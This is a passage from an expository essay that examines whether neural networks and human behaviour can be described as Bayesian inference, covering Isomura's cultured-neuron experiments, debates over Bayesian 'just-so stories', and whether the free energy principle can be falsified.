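A single neuron that reads the doctor's test is enough to show how the match works. Let x be 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one, and let v be the neuron's activity. A cost function of the kind they derive is

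L(v) = v ln v + (1 − v) ln(1 − v) − v(w₁x + h₁) − (1 − v)(w₀x + h₀).

The w's are connection strengths and the h's are firing thresholds. Now take a doctor with a prior probability of illness p, who sees the test result and holds the belief q that the patient is ill. The free energy of that belief is

F(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) − q ln[P(x | ill) p] − (1 − q) ln[P(x | healthy)(1 − p)].

These are the same function if v equals q and each bracket in the first line equals the corresponding logarithm in the second. The neuron then lowers its cost by moving toward the posterior. Its activity depends only on the differences w = w₁ − w₀ and h = h₁ − h₀, and settles at

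v = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + h)).

With the doctor's error rates and a prior of 0.5, w is 2.23 and h is −1.25. The activity is 0.73 after a positive test and 0.22 after a negative one, which are exactly the posteriors that Bayes' rule gives. If only 10% of patients were ill, the connection strength would stay the same and h would fall to −3.45. The threshold h therefore contains the prior, which is the part left after subtracting what the connection strengths imply.

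Isomura and colleagues do this matching for the whole network. Their free energy and cost function differ only by a remainder that becomes negligible over time.

| Part of the network | Part of the Bayesian model |
|---|---|
| Activity of the middle layer | Posterior for the hidden states |
| Activity of the output layer | Posterior for the decisions |
| Connection strengths | Learned beliefs about how the world works and which decisions to take |
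| Adjustable part of the thresholds | Priors for states and decisions |
| Initial connection strengths | Priors for what the network will learn |
| Delayed chemical signal | Risk, a score from 0 to 1 for how badly things have gone |

A neuron's activity doesn't determine its prior. A test that detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 49% of healthy ones, combined with a prior of 0.59, gives the same w and h as before. The missing information comes from how the connections change. In the model, w₁ settles at the log odds that the input is on when the neuron is active, and w₀ at the log odds that it is on when the neuron is inactive. Anyone who knows both can work out the two error rates and then the prior, if the neuron follows this learning rule.

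### Whether the theorem does any work

Isomura and colleagues write that, as a corollary of the complete class theorem, "any neural network minimising a cost ..." can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. Later they state the theorem more carefully, for admissible decision rules, and conclude that some generative model with priors makes the decisions Bayes-optimal. This version is still looser than the textbook theorem, because a generative model includes the likelihood, which the theorem holds fixed.

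It is also unclear how a network that reduces its cost would meet the theorem's conditions. Admissibility depends on a rule's losses in each state of the world, but the network's cost is a function of only its inputs, activity and connections. Gradient descent lowers this cost without checking whether another rule would do better in every state.

Suppose our neuron starts with w = −2.23 and h = 1.25. Its activity is 0.27 after a positive test and 0.78 after a negative one, and each value minimizes a cost of the same form as before. A doctor who treated whenever the neuron's activity exceeded one half would treat after a negative test and not after a positive one, which is a dominated rule. But the matching still works, because the weights can be interpreted as a belief that the test works backwards.

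So the matching establishes the result, and Isomura and colleagues note that they derived it "without reference to the complete class theorem". They add that the theorem doesn't specify the form of the generative model, which they had to choose themselves. For neurons whose response is not the usual S-shape, they rely on the theorem, which they say guarantees that some pair of generative model and cost function exists. Because both can be chosen freely, a suitable pair is easy to find, and we learn little about the network from it.

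The later paper *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (Isomura, 2024) restricts the theorem to admissible rules that minimize the network's energy. It also derives arbitrary algorithms as gradient descent on an implicit energy function, so requiring a network to minimize some energy function excludes very little. In the 2022 model, the researchers find the cost function by integrating the equation for neural activity, a method that would work for almost any response curve.

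The assumption that the *same* cost also governs the connections is stronger. It implies a specific learning rule, in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger (Hebbian plasticity) while another term limits that growth. Real neurons might not follow this rule, so the result applies only to networks that do, although RIKEN (2022), the Japanese research institute where Isomura works, quotes him as saying that it covers "an arbitrary neural network".

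### Good and bad priors in a maze

Isomura and colleagues tested their network in simulated mazes. The agent had to get from the left side to the right edge within 20,000 time steps. It saw an 11 × 11 block of cells around it and chose among 256 plans, one for each possible sequence of four moves. At first it moved at random and failed. Over 100 sessions, it learned to reach the goal efficiently.

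The agent learned from the delayed risk signal. The researchers set the risk to 0 if the agent had moved far enough to the right over a certain period, to 0.45 if it had moved a shorter distance to the right, and to 0.55 if it hadn't moved right at all. The learning rule multiplies Hebbian change by one minus twice the risk, so it strengthened the connections behind the agent's recent decisions at full rate when the risk was 0, strengthened them at a tenth of that rate when it was 0.45, and weakened them at a tenth of that rate when it was 0.55. Without the delay, the agent failed far more often.

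The researchers thus used the risk signal to give the agent the goal of moving right. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's preferences are implicit in this signal.

Isomura and colleagues also varied the network's prior for its decisions by changing the thresholds in the output layer. For one agent, each of the 64 plans that begin with a step to the right had a prior probability of 0.0039, for a total of 25%. For two others, the totals were about 15% and 35%. The agent with the strongest bias to the right did better early on but later kept trying to go right when facing a wall. All three agents count as performing Bayesian inference. The implied priors may not match the true ones, so they call a generic network "typically suboptimal" for its task.

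The researchers then estimated the priors from the simulated neural activity alone, rebuilt the agents with those priors, and correctly predicted how they would learn in new mazes. This shows that the method can recover a prior from a network that meets the three assumptions, but it doesn't show that living neurons meet them.

### Forecasting how cultured neurons learn

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, took up that question with brain cells from rat embryos. They accept that the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so a match doesn't validate it. So they tried to predict data they hadn't used to fit the model.

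They grew about half a million cells in a dish with 64 electrodes. A computer generated two hidden signals, each on or off at random, and 32 of the electrodes delivered noisy mixtures of them to the cells as electrical pulses. Half of these 32 electrodes copied the first signal with probability 0.75 and the second otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Each session presented 256 patterns, one per second, followed by about four minutes of rest. One hundred sessions took about 14 hours.

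The cells gradually separated the signals, as Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015) had found in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*. Some came to respond more strongly when the first signal was on, and others when the second was. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, had compared such responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer but had not forecast them.

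For the forecast, the researchers estimated the thresholds and the initial connection strengths from the first 10 sessions. They then ran the model's equations forward through sessions 11 to 100 without using later recordings. Across 30 experiments, the predicted connection strengths differed from the estimated ones by less than 4%, even in the last session. The researchers also report predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100.

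This test could have failed if the cells had stopped telling the signals apart or had learned at a very different pace from the model, or if their connections had changed in ways that raised free energy. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of such experiments, calls the study "the most direct evidence yet" that these cultures perform Bayesian inference.

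The success is less impressive than it sounds, for several reasons. The researchers made the forecast after the experiments were over, and most of the recordings from untreated cultures came from the 2015 study. They grouped the electrodes by which signal drew the stronger average response over all 100 sessions, so data from the forecast period helped determine which responses the model had to predict. They also calculated the "observed" connection strengths from the recorded responses with the model's own formula, rather than measuring them directly, so the agreement on strengths isn't independent of the agreement on responses.

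The 4% figure also needs a baseline. The error measure compares how often each input was on when a group of neurons was active or inactive. If a culture separated the signals perfectly, these frequencies would be 0.875 or 0.625 for active neurons and 0.125 or 0.375 for inactive ones. A forecast of 0.5 for all of them, which assumes no learning, would have an error of 24% for this culture. The same forecast would have an error of 3.4% for a culture whose frequencies had moved only a third of the way from 0.5 to the values for perfect separation.

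The researchers also found that the predicted and estimated strengths were strongly correlated across connections, which rules out a forecast of 0.5 for every connection. The correlation is still compatible with a forecast that the strengths stay as they were in session 10. That forecast would be a natural alternative, especially since every session repeated the same 256 patterns, but the paper's main text doesn't compare it with the researchers' predictions.

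Because the cost function and the free energy are the same function, even a perfect forecast wouldn't favor the Bayesian description over the neural one. The forecast uses an S-shaped response and a Hebbian learning rule, which a neuroscientist could have written down without knowing about free energy. Isomura and colleagues argue that the Bayesian description is still useful because it determines the balance between Hebbian growth and the term that restrains it. A simple Hebbian rule without that balance can't separate the signals. But RIKEN quotes Isomura drawing a broader conclusion, that the free energy principle is "the self-organizing principle of biological neural networks". A failed forecast would have counted against this network model, and a proponent of the principle could have replied that the cells were using a different generative model.

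Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, repeated the stimulation with much denser electrode arrays, in 27 experiments on 12 cultures. Free energy fell again over the 100 sessions. Inputs came to move the network's beliefs further, which added to free energy, but those beliefs also accounted for the inputs better, which reduced it by more. This supports the earlier finding that free energy falls, at least when researchers calculate it with the same network model. Mayama and colleagues mainly studied a measure of how integrated the network's activity is, and didn't test whether early sessions could forecast later ones.

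### Drugs that change a prior

The 2023 study also used drugs to change the cells' excitability, which in the model means changing their prior. Bicuculline blocks an inhibitory signal and makes neurons more active, which corresponds to a higher prior probability that the hidden signals are on. Diazepam strengthens the same inhibitory signal and makes neurons less active, which corresponds to a lower prior probability. In simulations, a network with a prior of 0.5 learned to separate the signals, while networks with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 learned poorly. As in the simulations, the cultures' average responses were higher with bicuculline and lower with diazepam, and both drugs impaired learning.

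A third drug, APV, also impaired learning. It blocks receptors that neurons need to change their connections, so the natural explanation is that it interferes with learning itself without changing the prior. Someone who knew only that a treated culture had failed to separate the signals couldn't tell whether it had a bad prior or had lost part of its ability to learn. It would help to know which drug the researchers had used and whether average activity had gone up or down. Psychiatrists trying to explain a patient's behavior have the same problem and usually know much less about the cause.

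### Sound inference from an unusual prior

Isomura and colleagues suggest that their method might one day estimate the priors behind hallucinations and delusions. Other researchers had already described people with mental disorders as reasoning correctly from a model that doesn't fit the world. Kirchner, Eckert and Berg (2022), in *From Broken Models to Treatment Selection*, mention accounts of depression in which patients disregard good news because they hold negative beliefs with great confidence. They also cite a 2015 paper on addiction by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, for the general point that distorted models of the world can keep people from reaching their goals.

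Chamberlin (2023), in *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, calls the result "Bayes Optimal Pathology" and applies it to a form of psychotherapy. Coherence therapy assumes that a symptom makes sense given some unconscious belief, often formed early in life. The therapist sets up experiences that reveal the belief, for example by having clients imagine being without the symptom, and doesn't argue against the symptom itself. Clients then compare the belief with things they know that contradict it.

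Suppose someone never speaks up at work, and discovers in therapy that they believe anyone who speaks up will be humiliated. Staying silent is sensible given this belief, and a therapist who treated the silence as a malfunction might miss the belief that sustains it. Chamberlin reports that in more than half of the clients sampled, the symptom stopped as soon as they clearly identified the belief behind it.

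Chamberlin supports this approach with the complete class theorem, which he takes to suggest that *any* behavior is Bayes-optimal under some prior belief. The theorem covers only admissible decision rules, so it doesn't establish this. The broader claim is true if every part of the model can be chosen freely, but then it doesn't help a therapist. If a fitting belief can be found for any symptom, finding one is only weak evidence that it caused the symptom.

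The belief may also come from the therapist. To guard against this, Chamberlin has therapists use their guesses only to design the next exercise and never offer them to the client as interpretations. Relief from the symptom is better evidence than a good fit, although people recover for many reasons. A stronger test would compare clients who identify the belief the theory points to with clients who come to accept a different but equally plausible belief.

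Even a correctly identified belief may be ambiguous. The silent employee might think humiliation is very likely, or fairly unlikely but unbearable. Active inference represents both as priors. A therapist would probably want to know which it is, because correcting someone's estimate of a risk is different from making the risk easier to bear.

### Abnormal priors and broken inference

In *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues (2014) use active inference to study how people see themselves, but warn that it is difficult to apply to mental disorders. Any behavior can be explained as optimal inference given some priors and some utility function. Yet some behavior surely results from inference that has broken down, and they give dementia and drug-induced psychosis as likely examples. If a Bayesian model also fits these patients' behavior, that doesn't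 show that their inference is intact.

One of their own examples shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. In a pain experiment, people first received painful stimuli. They then received a placebo while the experimenters secretly switched to harmless stimuli, so that the treatment seemed to work. Finally, the experimenters secretly switched back to painful stimuli. In the full model, each pain rating depended on both the previous rating and the current sensation. This model best explained the ratings of people who didn't respond to the placebo. For people who did respond, a model that left out the current sensation did better.

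Comparing the two models shows that the groups differed, but the ratings alone fit two interpretations of the missing term. The responders may have failed to use their sensations, which would be a fault in the inference. Or they may have combined all the evidence correctly while believing that their sensations were uninformative, in which case the correct weight for them is close to zero.

More evidence can sometimes distinguish between the explanations. Moutoussis and colleagues mention a severely depressed patient of the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin who didn't think any better of herself after receiving a nice present. Imagine a patient who, after receiving a present, is 90% sure that she is a bad person, and suppose that good people receive presents four times as often as bad ones. She may have started out 97% sure (odds of 36 to 1) and correctly updated to 90% (9 to 1). Or she may have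 been 90% sure before the present and not updated.

Further presents would distinguish these two cases. If each one is independent evidence, correct updating would lower her certainty to 69% after the second present, 36% after the third and 12% after the fourth. A patient who doesn't update would remain at 90%. With an extreme prior, certainty would fall slowly at first and then rapidly, as long as the prior isn't exactly 1.

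But if she stays at 90%, her inference may still be sound. She may think that people give her presents out of pity, and do so equally often whether or not she is bad. Presents then wouldn't be evidence either way, and a Bayesian with that likelihood would also stay at 90%. A researcher could check this by asking her in advance what a present would mean, and then offering evidence that she regards as informative. If she still doesn't move, an unusual likelihood becomes a less plausible explanation.

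The researcher could also give her a neutral task, such as watching balls being drawn from one of two urns and judging which urn it is. If she updates normally about urns but not about herself, the problem probably lies in particular beliefs. If she has the same difficulty with both, a general impairment is more likely. Varying the order of the evidence can also help. When the fact can't change, someone who updates correctly reaches the same conclusion in any order, while someone who forgets early evidence gives too much weight to the latest. The researcher must make sure she knows the fact is fixed, because a Bayesian who thinks it might change should also give more weight to recent evidence.

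Kirchner and colleagues propose making such comparisons formal by simulating rival models of a symptom and seeing which best matches patients' behavior. For addiction, they suggest gambling tasks that distinguish deliberate information seeking from random exploration. This method can separate a bad prior from broken inference only if the rivals include models in which the updating itself fails. If all the models were Bayesian and differed only in their priors, the best match would always describe a patient who reasons correctly. Researchers should also test the models' predictions on a new task, as the neuron model was tested on later sessions, because a flexible enough model of either kind can fit the first task.

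Some patients may have both problems. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that paranoia could begin when certain unpleasant situations activate prior beliefs about hostile people. A reduced ability to think through more complicated but harmless explanations could then keep it going. A therapist who corrected only the beliefs would leave the patient just as likely to misread the next ambiguous situation.

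## Whether Bayesian accounts of behavior are unfalsifiable

If a therapist explains a client's silence by a prior belief and then learns that the client doesn't hold it, the therapist can propose another belief. If nothing limits the replacements, no finding can count against the claim that the client reasons correctly. Critics object that much of Bayesian psychology works like this. To judge the objection, we have to distinguish between theorems, frameworks and models.

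A theorem follows from its assumptions, so no experiment can refute it. If a doctor follows a dominated rule, the doctor's behavior doesn't meet the condition of the complete class theorem, so it isn't a counterexample.

A *framework* is a general method for building explanations. Bayesian psychologists typically ask what problem a person faces, work out the best solution for some prior, likelihood and loss, and compare it with what the person does. This method yields no predictions until someone specifies the problem, prior, likelihood and loss.

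A *model* fills in these ingredients for one task. The strict theory of the doctor is a model that fixes the prior, error rates and losses, and the clinic's records could refute it. Many published models fix some ingredients and fit others to the data, so how much they rule out varies.

### The critics' argument

In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, the practice of deriving theories of the mind from the task and the environment while mostly ignoring mechanisms. They also observed that Bayesian researchers rarely compare Bayesian models that make different assumptions. Nick Chater and other Bayesian researchers replied that Jones and Love had imagined the fundamentalists.

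A year later, the psychologists Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, made a broader charge. A "just-so story" is an explanation that someone has made up to fit a known fact, like Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Bayesian account of behavior needs a prior, a likelihood and a utility function, and often a list of the hypotheses that the person considers.
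2. For any behavior, some choice of these ingredients makes it optimal.
3. Researchers often choose the ingredients after seeing the behavior, without independent evidence for them.
4. They would therefore have called the behavior optimal whatever people had done.
5. So a good fit is little evidence that people are nearly optimal or that their brains compute with probabilities.

If researchers can freely choose all the ingredients a Bayesian account needs, some choice will fit any behavior, as the "anything goes" constructions showed. Once they fix one or two, the remaining choices may not fit every behavior. The argument that Bayesian accounts are unfalsifiable therefore depends on what researchers do in practice, and Bowers and Davis support it with published cases.

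### Speed in fog

Objects seem to move more slowly when they have little contrast with their background. This may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained the illusion as optimal inference. In fog, the visual evidence is less reliable, so the prior has more influence. If the prior favors slow speeds, the estimated speed drops.

Suppose the prior for speed is normal with mean 0 and variance K, and the eye's measurement m has an error variance of s. The best estimate under squared error is then

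m K / (K + s).

If the standard deviation is 30 km/h for the prior and 10 km/h for the error, a car measured at 50 km/h seems to move at 45 km/h. If fog raises the standard deviation of the error to 30 km/h, the same car seems to move at 25 km/h.

This explanation depends mostly on the prior, and Weiss and colleagues wrote that they had no direct evidence for it, either from first principles or from measurements. To match the size of the illusion, they also added a "gain control" function that converts actual contrast into perceived contrast, which changes the likelihood. According to Bowers and Davis, Weiss and colleagues justified this function only by the improved fit. Bowers and Davis also doubt that an optimal observer would use one prior for everything that moves, since oncoming cars are usually faster than leaves in the wind.

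In 2006, Peter Thompson and colleagues reported that low contrast makes slow objects look slower but often makes fast ones look faster. The formula above can't produce this, because more error always pulls the estimate toward zero. Alan Stocker and Simoncelli noted that the Bayesian model could fit such a result with a prior that increases at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that the only reason to adopt this prior would be the data it has to explain.

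Tweedie's formula for the mean of a posterior shows why the new prior would work. When errors are small, the estimate is approximately

m + s × (slope of the logarithm of the prior at m).

People underestimate speed where the prior decreases with speed and overestimate it where the prior increases. A researcher can infer the prior's required slope from the observed bias at each speed, so some prior will fit almost any pattern of biases at one level of contrast.

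But the same formula restricts what can happen at other levels of contrast. Once the slope is fixed, doubling the error variance should double the bias at every speed. If the bias grew by the wrong amount, a gain control function could still make the model fit, since it changes how large the error is at each contrast. It couldn't do so if lowering the contrast turned an underestimate into an overestimate at the same speed, because no prior can produce that reversal while errors stay small. Bowers and Davis are right that the choice of prior was not evidence that motion perception is optimal, but the model would not have fit every possible result.

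### Four cards

A classic reasoning puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason uses four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Only the A and the 7 can refute the rule, since a 7 with an A on its back would break it. Most people turn over the A, many turn over the 2, and few turn over the 7.

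Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that these choices are close to optimal if people are trying to learn about a larger set of cards. On this view, people compare the rule with the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated, and turn over the cards they expect to be most informative.

A simplified version of the model shows how much the expected information from each card depends on the assumed frequencies. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally probable at first, and that the share of As is the same under both, as is the share of 2s. The table gives the expected information in bits, where one bit would settle which hypothesis is true.

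| Card | 10% As and 20% 2s | 60% As and 80% 2s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.07 |

When As and 2s are rare, turning over the 2 is more useful than turning over the 7. The back of the 2 shows an A with probability 0.5 if the rule holds and 0.1 if letters and numbers are unrelated. For the 7, these probabilities are 0 and 0.1, so turning it over gives less evidence on average about whether the rule holds. When As and 2s are common, the 7 becomes the best card to turn over.

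Oaksford and Chater's explanation therefore works only if people assume that As and 2s are rare. Bowers and Davis point out that they aren't rare among the four cards. They also cite Walter Schroyens and Walter Schaeken's analysis of 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from a conditional statement. The same model fit those judgments only with relatively high probabilities. Oaksford and Chater answered that the contexts differ, because people treat the conditional as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion when judging conclusions. Another objection is that every card carries some information, so it isn't clear why people don't turn over all four. Oaksford and Chater attribute this to how people understand the instructions.

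Each answer is reasonable, but each adds an assumption in response to data. Still, the rarity assumption leads to a prediction that the original results didn't guarantee. People who are first shown a deck full of As and 2s should switch from the 2 to the 7. If they kept choosing the 2, that would be evidence against the model.

A different defense weakens the model more. Oaksford and Chater wrote that the mismatch found by Schroyens and Schaeken counts against their account only if the "algorithmic level" has no role in explaining behavior. The term comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who used it for the steps the mind takes to solve a problem and used "computational level" for the problem and its best solution. Bowers and Davis ask whether anything could refute a computational account if its supporters can blame failures on the algorithm. It also seems unfair to credit the computational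 account with the successes without checking whether the algorithm would change those too.

### Goalkeepers and readers

Researchers can also adjust the utility function. Goalkeepers stop the most penalty kicks when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Kickers mostly shoot low, although they score most often when they aim for the upper corners. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the players maximize something other than goals saved or scored. A goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after diving, and a kicker may feel worse about missing the net than about having the shot saved.

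Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but note that players who did maximize goals would also have counted as optimal, under a simpler utility function. A researcher could test the explanation by asking goalkeepers how they would feel in each case, or by checking whether they dive less when nobody is watching.

In Dennis Norris's model of word recognition, the Bayesian reader, the prior probability of a word depends on how often it appears in the language. This explains why people recognize common words faster. The age at which people learn a word also affects recognition, and Norris suggested that the prior could include this too. When a 50-millisecond flash of "table" speeds up recognition of TABLE, the explanation is that the flash temporarily raises the word's prior. A later version of the model also changed the likelihood, using a letter-coding scheme from another model, because the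 original scheme couldn't explain why "talbe" speeds up recognition of TABLE.

Bowers and Davis object to Norris's statement that the data had not influenced the model at all and that its behavior followed entirely from the requirement to make optimal decisions. They don't blame modelers for revising a model that failed.

### Testing models and judging frameworks

Griffiths, Chater, Norris and colleagues (2012) argue in their reply, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, that Bayesian modelers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. Instead, modelers work out the optimal solution to help explain behavior by its function. "Optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the problem, so a Bayesian model consists entirely of claims about which problem people are solving.

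In one example of the framing effect, people are more likely to accept a treatment described as having an 80% survival rate than one described as having a 20% mortality rate, although the two are the same. Craig McKenzie suggested that this makes sense if a speaker's choice of words usually carries information, for instance because doctors who favor a treatment tend to mention survival. Bowers and Davis cite this as another case where an added assumption makes apparently irrational behavior optimal. But the assumption is about how doctors talk, so a researcher could test it without looking at patients' choices.

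Griffiths and colleagues distinguish models from frameworks. They consider Bayesian models as falsifiable as any other empirical hypothesis, though a determined researcher can save any hypothesis by changing something else. Nobody can refute a framework directly, which they say is also true of the germ theory of disease and evolution by natural selection. A framework is productive if it keeps generating models whose new predictions hold up, rather than models that need patching.

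They add that the choices in Bayesian models stand out because modelers have to state them. Designers of neural networks also choose an architecture, a learning rule and a training set. Several non-Bayesian models of word recognition use the logarithm of a word's frequency simply because it fits the data, whereas in the Bayesian reader model the logarithmic relation follows from treating frequency as a prior.

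Bowers and Davis, in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), accept much of this. They say they never claimed Bayesian models had more free parameters than others, only that supporters often advertise them as having fewer. They agree that the framework should be judged by how productive it is. But they doubt that optimality is merely a tool, given titles such as "Motion illusions as optimal percepts". They also note that as the Bayesian reader model changed, Norris revised the likelihood and was willing to revise the prior, but kept the claim that readers are nearly optimal. If the model's content were a set of claims about the reader's problem, the priors and likelihoods should have been its central claims.

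This is the critics' most effective point because it shows that researchers protected the claim that people are optimal. A model with a stated prior can fail, but if its author then replaces the prior and still concludes that people are optimal, the failure hasn't counted against that conclusion. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies to the general conclusion that people are optimal, not to the individual models.

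Bowers and Davis also say that computational accounts are harder to refute because they don't predict response times or the effects of brain damage. Griffiths and colleagues, however, compare such accounts to the aerodynamics of bird flight, which explains the shape of a wing without describing bones and muscles. This is a fair defense of a theory with limited scope, but it also means that the success of a computational account doesn't support claims about how the brain computes.

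### How much a good fit is worth

Probability theory shows why a flexible theory gains less support from the behavior it fits. The doctor can follow one of four non-randomized rules. Suppose that a theory with a free prior, likelihood and loss gives each rule a probability of 1/4, and that we compare it with the hypothesis that doctors pick one of the four by drawing lots. Both hypotheses give the same probability to whichever rule the doctor follows, so the observation favors neither. A theory that predicted in advance that the doctor would follow the test would gain support by a factor of 4 if the doctor did, and would be refuted otherwise. A researcher who picks the matching model afterwards can't claim this factor of 4, because they would have picked a different model if the doctor had followed a different rule.

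Researchers can make a Bayesian account falsifiable by choosing its assumptions, such as the prior, independently of the behavior it is meant to explain. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked students questions such as how long a man who is now 39, or 83, will live, and took the prior from actual life spans. The students' answers often matched the Bayesian prediction, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that the results were inconsistent with heuristics that ignore priors.

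The charge of unfalsifiability fails here because people's answers could have contradicted the Bayesian model, but other explanations might fit equally well. Michael Mozer and colleagues built a model in which each answer relied on only two remembered cases, and it matched the data just as well. Later experiments by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues favored the Bayesian model. Bowers and Davis consider Mozer's model a straw man, and suggest that students may simply know that people live to about 75 and adjust the figure only for men who are already older. Griffiths and colleagues respond that comparisons with rival models are common, and cite one study that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives.

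### The free energy principle as mathematics

It is harder to say what kind of claim the free energy principle is. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, note that it has been called a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. The differences matter because a natural law could turn out to be false, while an imperative is neither true nor false.

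In an interview with Sobrado in *If I Exist I Have Adapted*, Friston answers that the free energy principle is a tool or method, "not a theory". He compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. To use that principle, a physicist writes down a function called a Lagrangian, which determines a number, the action, for every path an object might take. The object follows a path whose action stays the same, to a first approximation, if the path changes slightly.

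*Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) develops this comparison. A physicist can derive the motion from the Lagrangian, but can also work backwards from the motion to a Lagrangian that fits. Presumably some Lagrangian fits any law of motion, so no motion could refute the principle. (This is nearly right. Some laws of motion have no Lagrangian unless the physicist adds extra variables.)

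The principle of least action shows that a principle can be useful in science without being falsifiable. It is useful because physicists can write the Lagrangian for many systems with one rule, kinetic minus potential energy. For a ball of mass m at height h with speed v, the Lagrangian is ½mv² − mgh, which implies that the ball accelerates downward at g. With measured masses and forces, the same rule gives the swing of a pendulum and the orbit of a planet. A physicist who wrote a new Lagrangian to fit each observation would have explained nothing. Active inference has no equally strict rule for writing generative models. Modelers write a new model for each task and often base its preferences on the behavior they want to reproduce.

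Proponents call the resulting claims "as if" claims. According to *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024), we can model an object's dynamics as if they were inference because free energy is a *Lyapunov function* of those dynamics, meaning that it never increases as the system evolves.

A ball sinking through honey in a bowl is a simple example. Let x be its distance from the center, x²/2 its height, and −x its velocity. Define a probability P(x) proportional to exp(−x²/2). The surprisal −ln P(x) is the height plus a constant, so it falls as the ball sinks. The ball moves as if it expected to be at the bottom and acted to avoid surprise. This description is true, but we had to know the shape of the bowl to write down P. Friston's systems have more structure, with a boundary that lets us interpret what happens inside as beliefs about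 what is outside. But as with the ball, we can't get the right probabilities from the free energy principle alone.

The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argued in a 2025 book, *The Idealized Mind*, that we can describe the brain as performing inference only by idealizing it. Friston replies in *The Physics of 'As If'* that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. He argues that inference can describe neural dynamics exactly at a suitable scale, just as astronomers can treat the moon as a sphere without approximation at the scale they work at, although someone landing on it needs to know about craters. Even if this is correct, the equivalence can't show that the Bayesian description is better, just as it couldn't for the neural network whose cost function matched its free energy.

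Some proponents claim that the free energy principle is better than other methods. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) call it a mathematical statement and conclude that it is "the ideal model of generic systems in statistical physics". A proof that a method is valid can't show that it is ideal, because that depends on how well other methods do the same job.

### From existence to inference

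In *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, Hohwy (2020) defends the principle as an analysis of what it means for a self-organizing system to exist, and concludes that it doesn't need empirical evidence.

Hohwy's argument starts with a system that could be in many states but tends to visit only states 17 to 21, so we are unlikely to find it in state 87. He calls this a trivial consequence of how he defines existence. If the visited states define the system's model, then existing means mostly avoiding states that are surprising under that model. Since the world keeps changing, the system has to act to stay in its usual states. But it can't calculate how surprising its sensations are, because that would require knowing how often it occupies every possible state. It must therefore use a quantity it can evaluate, such as free energy.

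The early steps of the argument are about how often a system is in each state, but the conclusion is about the mechanism that produces those frequencies. The float valve in a water tank keeps the level within a narrow range because the rising float shuts the inlet. It doesn't need to evaluate surprise or free energy. A defender could answer that the valve behaves as if it minimized free energy, but would then be giving up the stronger conclusion about what the system evaluates. Analyzing the concept of existence may establish that persistent systems avoid improbable states, but we have to study brains to find out whether they do so by updating probabilities.

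Hohwy also gives a more practical reason to accept the principle. He wants to understand how organisms can learn without a teacher who supplies the right answers, and argues that theories that conform to the principle describe systems that learn this way. On this view, the principle constrains theories of perception and action. Someone who doesn't share Hohwy's aim has less reason to adopt the principle.

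### What evidence for process theories supports

Proponents distinguish the free energy principle from *process theories*, which describe how a particular system minimizes free energy. One is predictive coding, the hypothesis that higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back prediction errors. Experiments can count for or against predictive coding. Active inference is also a process theory when researchers use it to explain how brains choose actions.

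The successes of process theories can't support the principle if it is a theorem, because we should already be certain of it, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of 1. If the principle is instead the claim that brains are systems to which the theorem applies, evidence could support it, but only if other evidence could count against it.

Friston derives predictive coding from the free energy principle by adding three approximations, known as mean-field, adiabatic and Laplace. The Laplace approximation, for example, treats beliefs as bell-shaped distributions. If experimenters found that the brain doesn't exchange predictions and errors, a proponent could drop one of the approximations and keep the principle. Because that finding wouldn't count against the principle, the opposite finding wouldn't support it. The same is true of the forecasts of how cultured neurons learn.

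The principle could still be valuable as a framework if it led researchers to new process theories that made successful predictions and that they would have been unlikely to find otherwise. Griffiths and colleagues apply this standard to Bayesian psychology. Predictive coding is weak evidence that the principle meets it, because Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential version of predictive coding in 1999, before Friston derived it from free energy.

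Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He does not object to the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus process sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference, even if the calculations include a term called variational free energy, because that hypothesis might be false.

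*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* rejects Byrnes's arguments as either invalid or too weak to show that people shouldn't use the principle. It also argues that active inference fails as a general theory of agency because it can't yet handle some ways in which inference and decisions depend on context. It compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful despite its limits. This is a stronger defense than calling the subject mathematics, because Newtonian mechanics made testable claims about planets, and the orbit of Mercury contradicted them.

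### Tests against rival theories

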